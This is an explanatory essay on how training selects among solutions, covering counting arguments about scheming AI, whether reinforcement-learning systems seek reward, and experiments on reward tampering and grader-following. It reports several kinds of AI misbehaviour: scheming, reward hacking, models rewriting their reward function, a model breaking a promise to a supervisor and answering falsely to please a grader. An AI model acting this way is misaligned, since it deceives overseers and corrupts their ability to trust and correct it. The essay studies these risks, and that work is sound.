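Wurgaft and colleagues knew both strategies in advance, so they could write them as programs and compare their compressed sizes. They acknowledge that compressed size is only a rough guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. Nobody has an equally clear way to compare the complexity of "go right" and "get the coin" inside a game agent.

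### Comparing the losses of two rivals

In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) predict copying from the training loss alone. They trained small diffusion models on *N* artificial examples drawn from a few clusters. Each model had *M* adjustable centers, so it could represent the true clusters if *M* was at least the number of clusters, and could store every example if *M* equaled *N*. They compared two idealized models, one that represents the true clusters and one that stores *M* of the examples. They hypothesize that a trained model copies once the idealized model that stores examples has the lower training loss of the two.

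At a single noise level, the storing rival's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about C(1 − M/N)dσ². For the generalizing rival, the excess is about dσ²/(1 + ψσ²). Here *d* is the number of dimensions, σ² is the variance within a cluster, ψ is the ratio of signal to noise, and C is a constant between 1 and 2. The two are equal when

M/N = 1 − 1/(C(1 + ψσ²)).

If C is 1 and ψσ² is 4, the switch to copying should come at M = 0.8N, or 160 centers for 200 examples.

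The trained models switched at about four-fifths of *N*, usually within one or two centers of the prediction. The full loss combines many noise levels, and Buchanan and colleagues chose the weight of each so that the predicted switches matched the observed ones, which makes the agreement less impressive. The stronger evidence is that one choice of weights also worked for combinations of training-set size, dimension and number of clusters that they had left out of the fitting. On artificial pictures of clothing in random colors, they saw a similar switch but did not predict its location.

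Comparing the training losses of possible solutions works well when a network's limited capacity prevents it from storing everything, as in Morris and colleagues' language models. But the comparison leaves out training time. Bonnaire and colleagues' face generators could store their training images, so the solution that stored them had the lower loss from the start, yet the generators produced new faces for a long time before they copied. When two solutions have the same loss, as in CoinRun, comparing losses can't predict which one the network will learn.

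### When training starts from an already trained model

Researchers developed all these accounts for networks that start from random weights, but a trained language model's existing tendencies often determine how further training changes it. For such a model, the volume account would have to consider only the solutions that training can reach from its starting weights, instead of all the solutions that fit the training data. The theorem about subliminal learning, which requires shared starting weights, shows how much the starting weights can matter.

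The persona selection model is the closest counterpart to Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, because both weigh evidence from training examples against an initial preference. But in the persona selection model, that preference comes from the characters in the pretraining text and is much harder to measure than the size of a compressed program. The persona selection model can therefore suggest which traits will spread from the training examples, but not how strongly or after how many steps.

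## The argument from counting possible goals

The accounts in the previous section compare the solutions that could fit a network's training data. Some AI safety researchers similarly compare the goals that could lead a system to perform well in training. They worry about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training as a means to another goal it pursues later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines schemers more narrowly, as systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that ordinary methods would produce a schemer if developers used them to train a goal-directed model on long real-world tasks, and the model understood its own situation and was somewhat more capable than humans.

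### The strict and hazy versions

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model could earn a high reward because it values gold coins, because it values something that nearly always comes with them, or because it values the reward itself. All these goals are closely tied to what training rewards. A schemer could instead want as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time, and collect coins only because doing well in training helps it gain power later. Carlsmith sets out the argument in four steps:

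1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn a high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue such goals.
3. In this sense, there are more possible schemers with a high reward than non-schemers with one.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

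The condition in the second step may not hold. The usual reason given for a model to scheme is that a high reward would protect its goals from further changes. Carlsmith doubts that this protection would be reliable, because training continues to adjust the weights of a model that performs well.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully accept the last step, which treats training as if it picked at random among the models with a high reward. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ goals that lead to scheming for every one that does not. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset the greater number of goals that lead to scheming, and training a large model may take more than a million steps.

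Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, scheming deserves substantial probability. This argument still depends on the number of goals that would lead to scheming. Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the idea that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get raises, because only one peculiar goal would lead to that behavior.

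### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this form of argument must be flawed, because a parody of it predicts that trained networks will overfit, when they usually generalize. To do well on new data, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can give any answers outside its training set. More of the possible networks therefore overfit, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one that does.

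Their example is the addition of two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these sums to each pair, so there are 19,999^(100,000,000) functions, or about 1.10 × 10^(430,100,828). A training set of 992 problems fixes 992 of the answers, which leaves 19,999^(99,999,008) functions that fit it perfectly, or about 2.75 × 10^(430,096,561).

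A typical function among these gets about one new sum in 20,000 right. The share that gets more than half of the new sums right is roughly one in 10^(185,000,000), which was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. If training picked among these functions at random, no network would learn to add.

The example comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), which reports training more than 1,000 transformers at each of several training-set sizes. Performance began to improve much more steeply at about 415 examples. We would not expect this change from the number of functions, which loses only about 2,500 of its 430 million digits as the training set grows from 415 examples to 992.

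The parody also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions that fail on new data. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, when the starting weights and learning rate are adjusted to the width.

### Deliberately spoiled networks

One possible explanation is that networks cannot represent the functions that fail. The random-label experiment already suggests otherwise, and Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, tested this directly. They trained networks to classify the training examples correctly and a separate set of examples incorrectly, using the loss

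L = (1 − β) · average of −log *p* on the training set + β · average of −log(1 − *p*) on the separate set,

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer and β sets how much the separate examples count. The last term is small when the network is confidently wrong.

They first trained a network in the ordinary way to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. It fitted the training points perfectly and classified 98.5% of new points correctly. Then they started the spoiled training from many stages of this run. Near each of these starting points, they found weights that fitted the training points almost perfectly but classified less than 53% of new points correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

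The result was similar for photographs of house numbers. An ordinary network and a spoiled one, with the same architecture, starting weights and other settings, both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images, the ordinary network scored 97.1% and the spoiled one scored 28.2%.

Bad solutions therefore exist near the path of ordinary training, but training avoids them. Huang and colleagues explain this by the volume of weight space around each solution, as in the earlier volume account. When there are many weights, small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. If one region is 1% narrower than another in every direction, then with 10,000 weights its volume is 0.99^(10,000) of the other's, or about 10⁴⁴ times smaller. Fan and colleagues later found that spoiled solutions also typically occupied smaller volumes for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Adding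 wrongly labeled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make the volume noticeably smaller.

Ordinary training can reach bad solutions from some starting points. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on the true ones. These networks fitted the true labels but generalized badly unless the second stage also included altered copies of the training examples and a penalty on large weights. The tendency of training to find good solutions from random weights might therefore not extend to a model that has already acquired a bad goal.

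### Functions, programs and parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the parody counts functions, whereas a valid argument has to count programs or weight settings, much as the volume account does.

Suppose a program has 1,000 bits. A simple rule takes up 100 of them and the other 900 have no effect, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute it. A lookup table uses 600 bits to store the training answers, and the other 400 determine its answers to new inputs. So 2⁴⁰⁰ programs memorize, and each may compute a different function. Counting functions therefore favors memorization by up to 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1, even though 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many programs compute the rule as memorize. Hubinger concludes that a proper count correctly predicts generalization, so the parody does not discredit counting.

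In the discussion that followed the essay, Steven Byrnes applied the same reasoning to goals. A program whose goal is helpfulness has to use some of its bits to specify that goal, while a schemer's goal can be whatever those bits contain. If the specification takes 50 bits, schemers have an advantage of 2⁵⁰ to 1. But a schemer also has to work out that it should behave well for now, and if that takes more than 50 additional bits, the advantage disappears. Byrnes argues that it takes few or none, because any very powerful AI system would already be able to plan and deceive.

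Carlsmith had compared these requirements using rough figures and reached a different conclusion. If a model knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, pointing to one of them as its goal takes about 50 bits, or perhaps 50 of a trillion parameters. Deciding to play along with training might take 10 of the 10,000 consecutive steps that a model can compute before it answers, or 0.1%. Carlsmith therefore guesses that schemers lose more from the additional reasoning than they gain from a simpler goal, but calls this a toy calculation. The calculation compares storage with computing time, and nobody knows how training trades one for the other.

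Hubinger acknowledged that researchers do not understand the space of weight settings well enough to count the schemers in it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, took this as a reason to reject the argument. Turner agreed that counting weight settings is more appropriate than counting functions, but objected that nobody has estimated what volume of weight space leads to scheming. Turner holds that counting provides about zero evidence until someone does. Belrose likewise answered that more weight settings might produce schemers, but that this is an empirical claim that could easily be false.

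Turner's objection to the strict argument is sound. Hubinger's correction shows how a counting argument could work but doesn't provide the count. However, Turner did not claim that alignment is easy, and left out systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's 25% estimate concerns models trained on long real-world tasks, so he and Turner are partly discussing different systems.

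A count also depends on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random radius and then a random point on it for the chord to cross at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and the same applies to "random goal".

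One reply to this essay was that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any description. The author answered that natural selection often produces legs, even though very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but this evidence is weaker the less the count has to do with how developers train a system.

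### What ignorance about training justifies

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that the hazy argument is meant for people who don't know what training favors. In his example, Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it very likely that he chose a Chinese one. The city also has 1,000 movie theaters and 100 golf courses, and we then learn that Bob recently played golf. Counting venues would have led us to guess a movie instead, but Carlsmith doubts that this mistake should change our guess about the restaurant much.

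It would be different if Bob had sought out Mexican restaurants in other cities. Similarly, networks' ability to generalize is evidence against scheming if whatever makes them generalize also works against schemers. Carlsmith doesn't think Belrose and Pope have shown that it does. A preference for simple solutions could be what makes networks generalize, but it might favor schemers if their goals can be simpler.

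The golf example probably understates the problem. If Bob had ignored the number of venues on hundreds of outings, we would stop using that number to predict where he goes, even without knowing what he likes. Networks have generalized on a great many tasks where counting functions would have led us to expect overfitting. This record also weakens the hazy argument, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely.

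Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting an argument for scheming is not enough to support such a low figure without evidence against scheming. They offer some, including the spectral bias of neural networks toward smooth functions, which makes scheming less likely because a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape. But this bias is weaker evidence about language models, which already respond very differently to small changes in a prompt. Carlsmith also pointed out that some arguments for scheming depend on the path training takes and rely only partly on counting.

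Another objection is that networks avoid overfitting because people noticed the problem and learned to prevent it. On this view, expecting overfitting was reasonable before anyone had found good methods, and AI developers are now in a similar position with scheming. The history partly supports this. Regularizers, the best-known remedies, made only a small difference in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but architecture matters much more. Huang and colleagues compared a network with 269,722 weights and a linear model with 298,369 on CIFAR-10. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the network classified 92% of new images correctly and the linear model only 49%. Researchers could choose the better architecture because they could measure its accuracy on held-out images.

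### Goals as inner parts or as descriptions

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favor one. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a version that applies only to whatever explains the other facts. This version could save the argument about scheming if an AI system had a separate "goal slot" whose content explained its behavior. One could then count goals without counting behaviors, and the parody would no longer apply.

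Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's version. They also reject goal realism, their name for the view that goals are inner parts which explain behavior. On their own view, goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and to say that it has a goal is to describe a pattern in its behavior.

One of their reasons is that a separate goal slot would be inefficient, because the rest of the network would have to keep information useful for any goal that might be in the slot instead of specializing in the task it trains on. They also argue that an explicit inner objective can be a poor guide to what a system does. Suppose a hospital's program generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.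 The program would be exploiting the classifier's mistakes, not following a clever strategy to prevent lawsuits.

Carlsmith objects that goals explain some behavior. A person buys a plane ticket to New York because they plan to go there, and an AI system that reasons about explicit goals as people do would have goals in more than a descriptive sense. But Carlsmith agrees that scheming would be a much stranger idea if AI systems had goals only in the descriptive sense. The CoinRun agent, whose policy and critic learned different substitutes for the coin, is easier to describe in the reductionist way, but it did not do the kind of planning that scheming requires.

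Reductionism does not remove the problem of predicting behavior in new situations. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. They reply that there is no precise inner goal to discover, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But whether a frog in a room full of black pellets tries to eat them depends on which pattern it follows. Belrose and Pope accept that nobody knows which patterns will dominate when an AI system is far from its training data.

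### What held-out data can show

A network that has only memorized its training set fails on held-out examples, so researchers can test the parody's conclusion, and it is usually false. A schemer would do well on the same test, because it behaves differently only when it expects to gain from doing so. It would also try to recognize tests designed to make it expect such a gain. Good results on held-out data are therefore much weaker evidence against scheming than against memorization.

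The analogy still holds in part. Training tends to find networks that succeed on held-out examples, so it can favor good solutions even where the loss does not distinguish them from bad ones. However, this known preference is for rules that continue to work on similar data, and "do well in training until there is a chance to gain power" is also such a rule. The spoiled networks are not evidence about whether training disfavors this rule, because Huang and colleagues trained them to fail on ordinary new examples. A closer comparison would need networks that pass every ordinary test and fail only in rare situations.

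Diffusion models that copy their training images after long training are an exception to the claim that networks generalize. They do not support the counting argument, though, since copying is the rarest solution of all and models eventually learn it because it lowers the loss. The relevant question about scheming may therefore be whether it would earn more reward than the alternatives. If the additional reasoning involved in scheming worsens a model's performance, longer training should work against schemers, but if scheming improves performance, longer training could produce them.

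CoinRun creates difficulties for both sides. Its agents played new levels skillfully but ran past the coin, so a system can generalize well and still have the wrong goal. But a goal picked at random from those that fit the training levels would usually be far stranger than "go right". Moving the coin in a few training levels also made this failure much less common. As a later review of Belrose and Pope's essay points out, an astronomical number of strange goals would still have fitted those levels, so counting gives no reason to expect the improvement. The remedy worked because agents lost reward when they ran past the coin in those levels, whereas a schemer that recognized the levels as training would collect the coin and lose no reward.

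## Whether a trained system seeks its reward

A schemer would seek reward only as a means to another goal. A system trained by reinforcement learning might also come to seek reward for its own sake. In the most common training methods, the reward affects only how the weights change, and the system never receives it as an input. Textbooks still often describe these systems as trying to maximize reward.

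### How reward changes the weights

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the network picks an action *a* at random according to its own probabilities and earns a reward *R*. A computer then changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η*R* ∇log π(*a*).

Here π(*a*) is the probability the network gave to the action, η is the learning rate, and ∇log π(*a*) is the direction of change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The reward sets the size of the step.

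Suppose a network chooses between left and right, and its only weights are a score for each. To get probabilities, it takes *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Both scores start at zero, so each choice has a probability of 50%. The network picks left and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises the score for left by 0.5 and lowers the score for right by 0.5, which raises the probability of left to about 73%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 88%, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%.

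In a task with several steps, the multiplier for each action is usually the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, a reward of 1 delayed by two steps counts as 0.81. Many methods, including GRPO, also subtract an average.

Nothing in this update indicates to the network that a reward exists. One step of imitation learning on a recorded "left" would have changed the two scores in exactly the same way.

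### After the rewards change sides

Suppose that training continues until the network picks left 99% of the time, and that left then starts to earn 0 and right 1. If training has stopped, the network keeps picking left. If training continues in its simplest form, each step is multiplied by the reward, so the weights change only when the network picks right, about once in 100 tries. The first time it does, the probability of left falls to about 93%.

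Other agents would switch much sooner. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. If it receives its past choices and rewards as inputs and has trained through many such swaps, it can change sides after perhaps five failures, even with its weights frozen. An agent that plans with a model of its situation could switch without failing at all if someone told it about the swap.

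A learning rule that uses reward only as a multiplier can therefore produce a policy that keeps track of reward. This does not prove that the policy's goal is reward, because the simple rule "change sides after five failures in a row" would produce the same behavior. An agent can also receive its rewards as an input without pursuing them. Shah and colleagues' agent could observe its own penalties and still followed its misleading partner.

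### Turner's three claims

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the assumption that a trained system will pursue reward. Turner claims that the definition of reward does not make it the system's goal, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward above everything else.

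The update formula supports the claim about definitions. The claim about reward functions is partly a matter of wording, since designers can choose rewards that rank outcomes by the designers' preferences, even though training uses those rewards only as multipliers in the update. The last claim is a prediction, and Turner added in 2023 that the argument for it covers policy-gradient methods.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about trash and cans, so the update that follows the button press strengthens those computations. It would strengthen thoughts about the button only if they were already influencing what the robot did. The robot could in principle learn to care about the room's blue walls, and Turner sees no more reason to expect it to care about the button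 than about the walls. A robot that later understood the button might avoid pressing it, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects equally for whatever accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, agents that seek red objects earn as much as agents that seek reward. The CoinRun agents learned to run right, which accompanied reward in their training. Evolution likewise selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their aim.

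Turner also discusses theorems that guarantee that some learning methods find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to discover every source of reward. A person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take a highly rewarding drug. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply, because a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

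### What Turner changed in 2025

Language models often cheat to earn reward, and some readers took this as evidence against Turner. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner replies that "reward hacking" refers to two things. One is specification gaming, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. The other is reward optimization, in which a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner considers almost all of the observed cases specification gaming.

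Turner withdrew the 2022 essay's argument that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, when its main values form. A language model has already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward if they help. The model may also have read that smart AI systems always try to maximize reward, and may act accordingly. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

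Turner made this testable by specifying what would count as a counterexample. A published result would have to show a system that, given a clear choice between completing a task and getting more reward without completing it, picks the reward. The system would have to do so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, because of ordinary reinforcement learning rather than instructions or examples. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns rewards. A second prediction, about the cause of this behavior, would fail only if researchers also showed that the behavior did not come from stereotypes about AI in the training text.

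Some cases are hard to classify under these conditions. A commenter on Turner's essay mentions a model that was supposed to speed up a function and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Another commenter classifies this as specification gaming, because the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function and not part of it. A model that hides a cheat from its grader is also borderline, because it both games the task and deceives the process that assigns the reward.

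Other commenters doubt that the distinction matters in practice. A finished system may have no reward signal to overwrite, in which case the two kinds of system could behave alike. But if training continues after release, a system that seeks the signal has a reason to take control of the computer that stores it, so developers would have to protect that computer.

### How often models rewrote their reward

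Turner's main evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment by Anthropic (2024). Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then tested whether the models would rewrite their own reward function. Turner reports that they did so in 8 of 33,000 trials (about 0.02%), but Anthropic reports 45 of 32,768 (about 0.14%). A model without this training never did it in 100,000 trials.

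Either figure is consistent with *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which puts the rate below 1%. The review adds that neither further training against gaming nor training to be harmless eliminated the behavior, and that the series of tasks was artificial and might have no counterpart in ordinary training.

The low rate fits Turner's prediction, because models that strongly wanted reward should have taken the opportunity much more often. But training on gameable tasks raised the rate from zero. The experiment also tested only for tampering, and Turner acknowledges that a system could choose ordinary actions because they lead to reward, without tampering with the reward function.

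### Different motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could produce. They start from the idea that training strengthens whatever computations lead to rewarded behavior. To predict which motives will survive, they ask what each would make the system do and whether that behavior would increase the motive's influence on the finished system.

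Suppose a programming agent earns a point for every test its program passes, and one of the ten tests is wrong. An agent that wants only what its developers intended leaves that test failing and earns 9 points. An agent with any of the motives in the table could earn 10.

| Motive | What the agent pursues | Likely behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in the current task | Acts as though a grader might still be scoring it |
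| Influence-seeking | Remaining the system that developers use | Whatever keeps it in use |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that requires power | Seeks power when it has a good opportunity |
| A mixture of narrower motives | Several aims, such as passing tests and pleasing a grader | Depends on the particular aims |

Since these motives can all score near the maximum, Mallen and Shlegeris argue that the outcome depends on implicit priors, their term for everything apart from the score that makes a motive more or less likely. A single goal that works in every task may be simpler to represent than a long list of habits, but habits are faster to apply. A reward-seeker can also skip the schemer's reasoning about why reward is useful. Many possible goals could lead to scheming, which would favor it if such counts are evidence at all. Pretraining, or a clear statement of what developers want, could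 favor the intended motive even though it scores slightly lower.

Training on varied tasks could also repeatedly strengthen a general motive to do what the grader wants. An agent with only narrow habits may have none that fits a new kind of task, while one that considers what the grader wants can often work it out. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motives may be enough.

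Mallen and Shlegeris do not give numbers for any of these influences, so their model is more useful for organizing the possibilities than for predicting which will occur. They also do not expect training to reach the highest possible score. Many current AI systems probably never tried some of the cheats that would have earned more reward, so training could not reinforce those cheats. If an agent loses reward for a crude cheat early on, it may never discover a subtle version that works.

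A more basic objection is that the model leaves out reflection. A system that can think about its own goals might revise them and end up with a motive other than the one that earned the most reward. According to a comment published with the essay, reflection will be among the main influences on the motives of powerful systems. Mallen has since agreed that it might be the dominant influence.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the model and partly addresses this objection. It suggests that a system that wants a high score on the current task may lose that desire if it reflects on it much, because "reward" has no clear meaning in many situations outside training, and because even a weak long-term goal gives a system more reason to preserve that goal. The reverse could also happen. If a schemer only has to earn reward in training, its reasoning about later goals may fade from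 disuse, leaving a system that simply seeks reward or influence.

### A formal definition of ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define when training leaves a goal open in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective *U* and another objective Ũ if the two objectives have the same set of best policies in every situation that training covers.

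In their example, a system judges whether programs are correct and receives an engineer's verdicts as feedback. *U* gives 1 point for the true answer, and Ũ gives 1 point for the answer the engineer would give.

| Program | True answer | Engineer's answer | Included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| Has an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Yes |
| Has a hidden bug | Incorrect | Correct | No |

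In training, giving the answers in the first two rows is the best policy under either objective. On programs with hidden bugs, a system that pursues Ũ answers "correct" every time and scores zero under *U*. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may produce any system that performs optimally in training, it may produce this one. More correct labels of the same kind would not prevent this.

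Errors in the feedback can make the problem worse. If the engineer misjudges some training programs in a way that a system can learn to predict, the objectives no longer have the same best policies, and giving the engineer's answers earns more reward than giving the true ones. Under the paper's assumptions, every system that performs optimally then predicts the engineer's answers instead of reporting the truth.

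The theorem shows what can happen but not how likely it is. It assumes a training method that does not favor any of several equally good systems, while real training has inductive biases. The definition also compares only the best policies, so a single training maze with its cheese away from the corner removes the ambiguity between "find the cheese" and "go to the corner", even though an agent could still learn to go to the corner.

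### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell apart two motives that lead to the same behavior in training, a researcher has to find or create a situation in which they would lead to different behavior. Reading a model's reasoning is not enough, according to Turner. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It might also want reward as a means to another goal, or for its own sake.

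In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, instead changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the first copy then used single quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would show that the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's, because a model that followed the leadership's would use single quotes more often in the second copy.

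The documents had to mention both authorities. In early tests, when they mentioned only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognize a test. One model that read them in a prompt chose the user's preference because it thought graders would reward that.

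They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the results changed much less over training.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

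| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing as it had before reading any documents. Believing the opposite changed its behavior more and made it mostly honest, so its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

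Training on tasks with exploitable tests had a similar effect. On a choice between two coding styles, this training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the exploits these models had learned, so a fixed habit of cheating on tests would not explain the change.

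These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such models have learned only habits unrelated to grading. They do not meet Turner's conditions for a counterexample, because the models followed the grader's supposed preferences without trying to alter the reward signal. But they partly fit one condition, a preference for reward over completing the task. In the honesty test, the late version usually put its promise ahead of the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a simpler case, an o3 version asked for a random odd number returned 4, because a note in its input indicated the grader rewarded even numbers. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how common the behavior is.

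The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. If the method finds no gap in another model, that model may not seek reward, or the documents may not have influenced it. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recalled the documents when asked about them but did not always use them in complicated tasks.

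### Evidence from inside the network and from honest tests

Measuring a network's internal activity could reveal thoughts about grading that the model does not write down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of such thoughts in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompts did not mention grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. According to passages from Anthropic's report quoted in an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking*, this mostly affected style and presentation and did not make the model noticeably more misaligned. A model can thus use information about its grader to earn reward without relying on that information for its more important choices.

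Højmark and colleagues' test also does not show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, since either motive would make it follow the grader. To distinguish the two, Redwood Research proposes honest tests, in which developers would truthfully offer a system full control of its own training on an isolated computer, including the power to set its reward to the maximum. A system that wants only reward should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterward, but one that wants to remain in use, or needs power later, has a reason to decline.

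The test works only if the system believes the offer, and a system may suspect that its developers will interrupt it. Training the system to decline may then teach a reward-seeker to distrust such offers, or favor systems that hide their motives better. A refusal is hard to interpret because it could come from a system that wants what its developers want, one that is protecting its future influence, or a reward-seeker that does not believe the offer.
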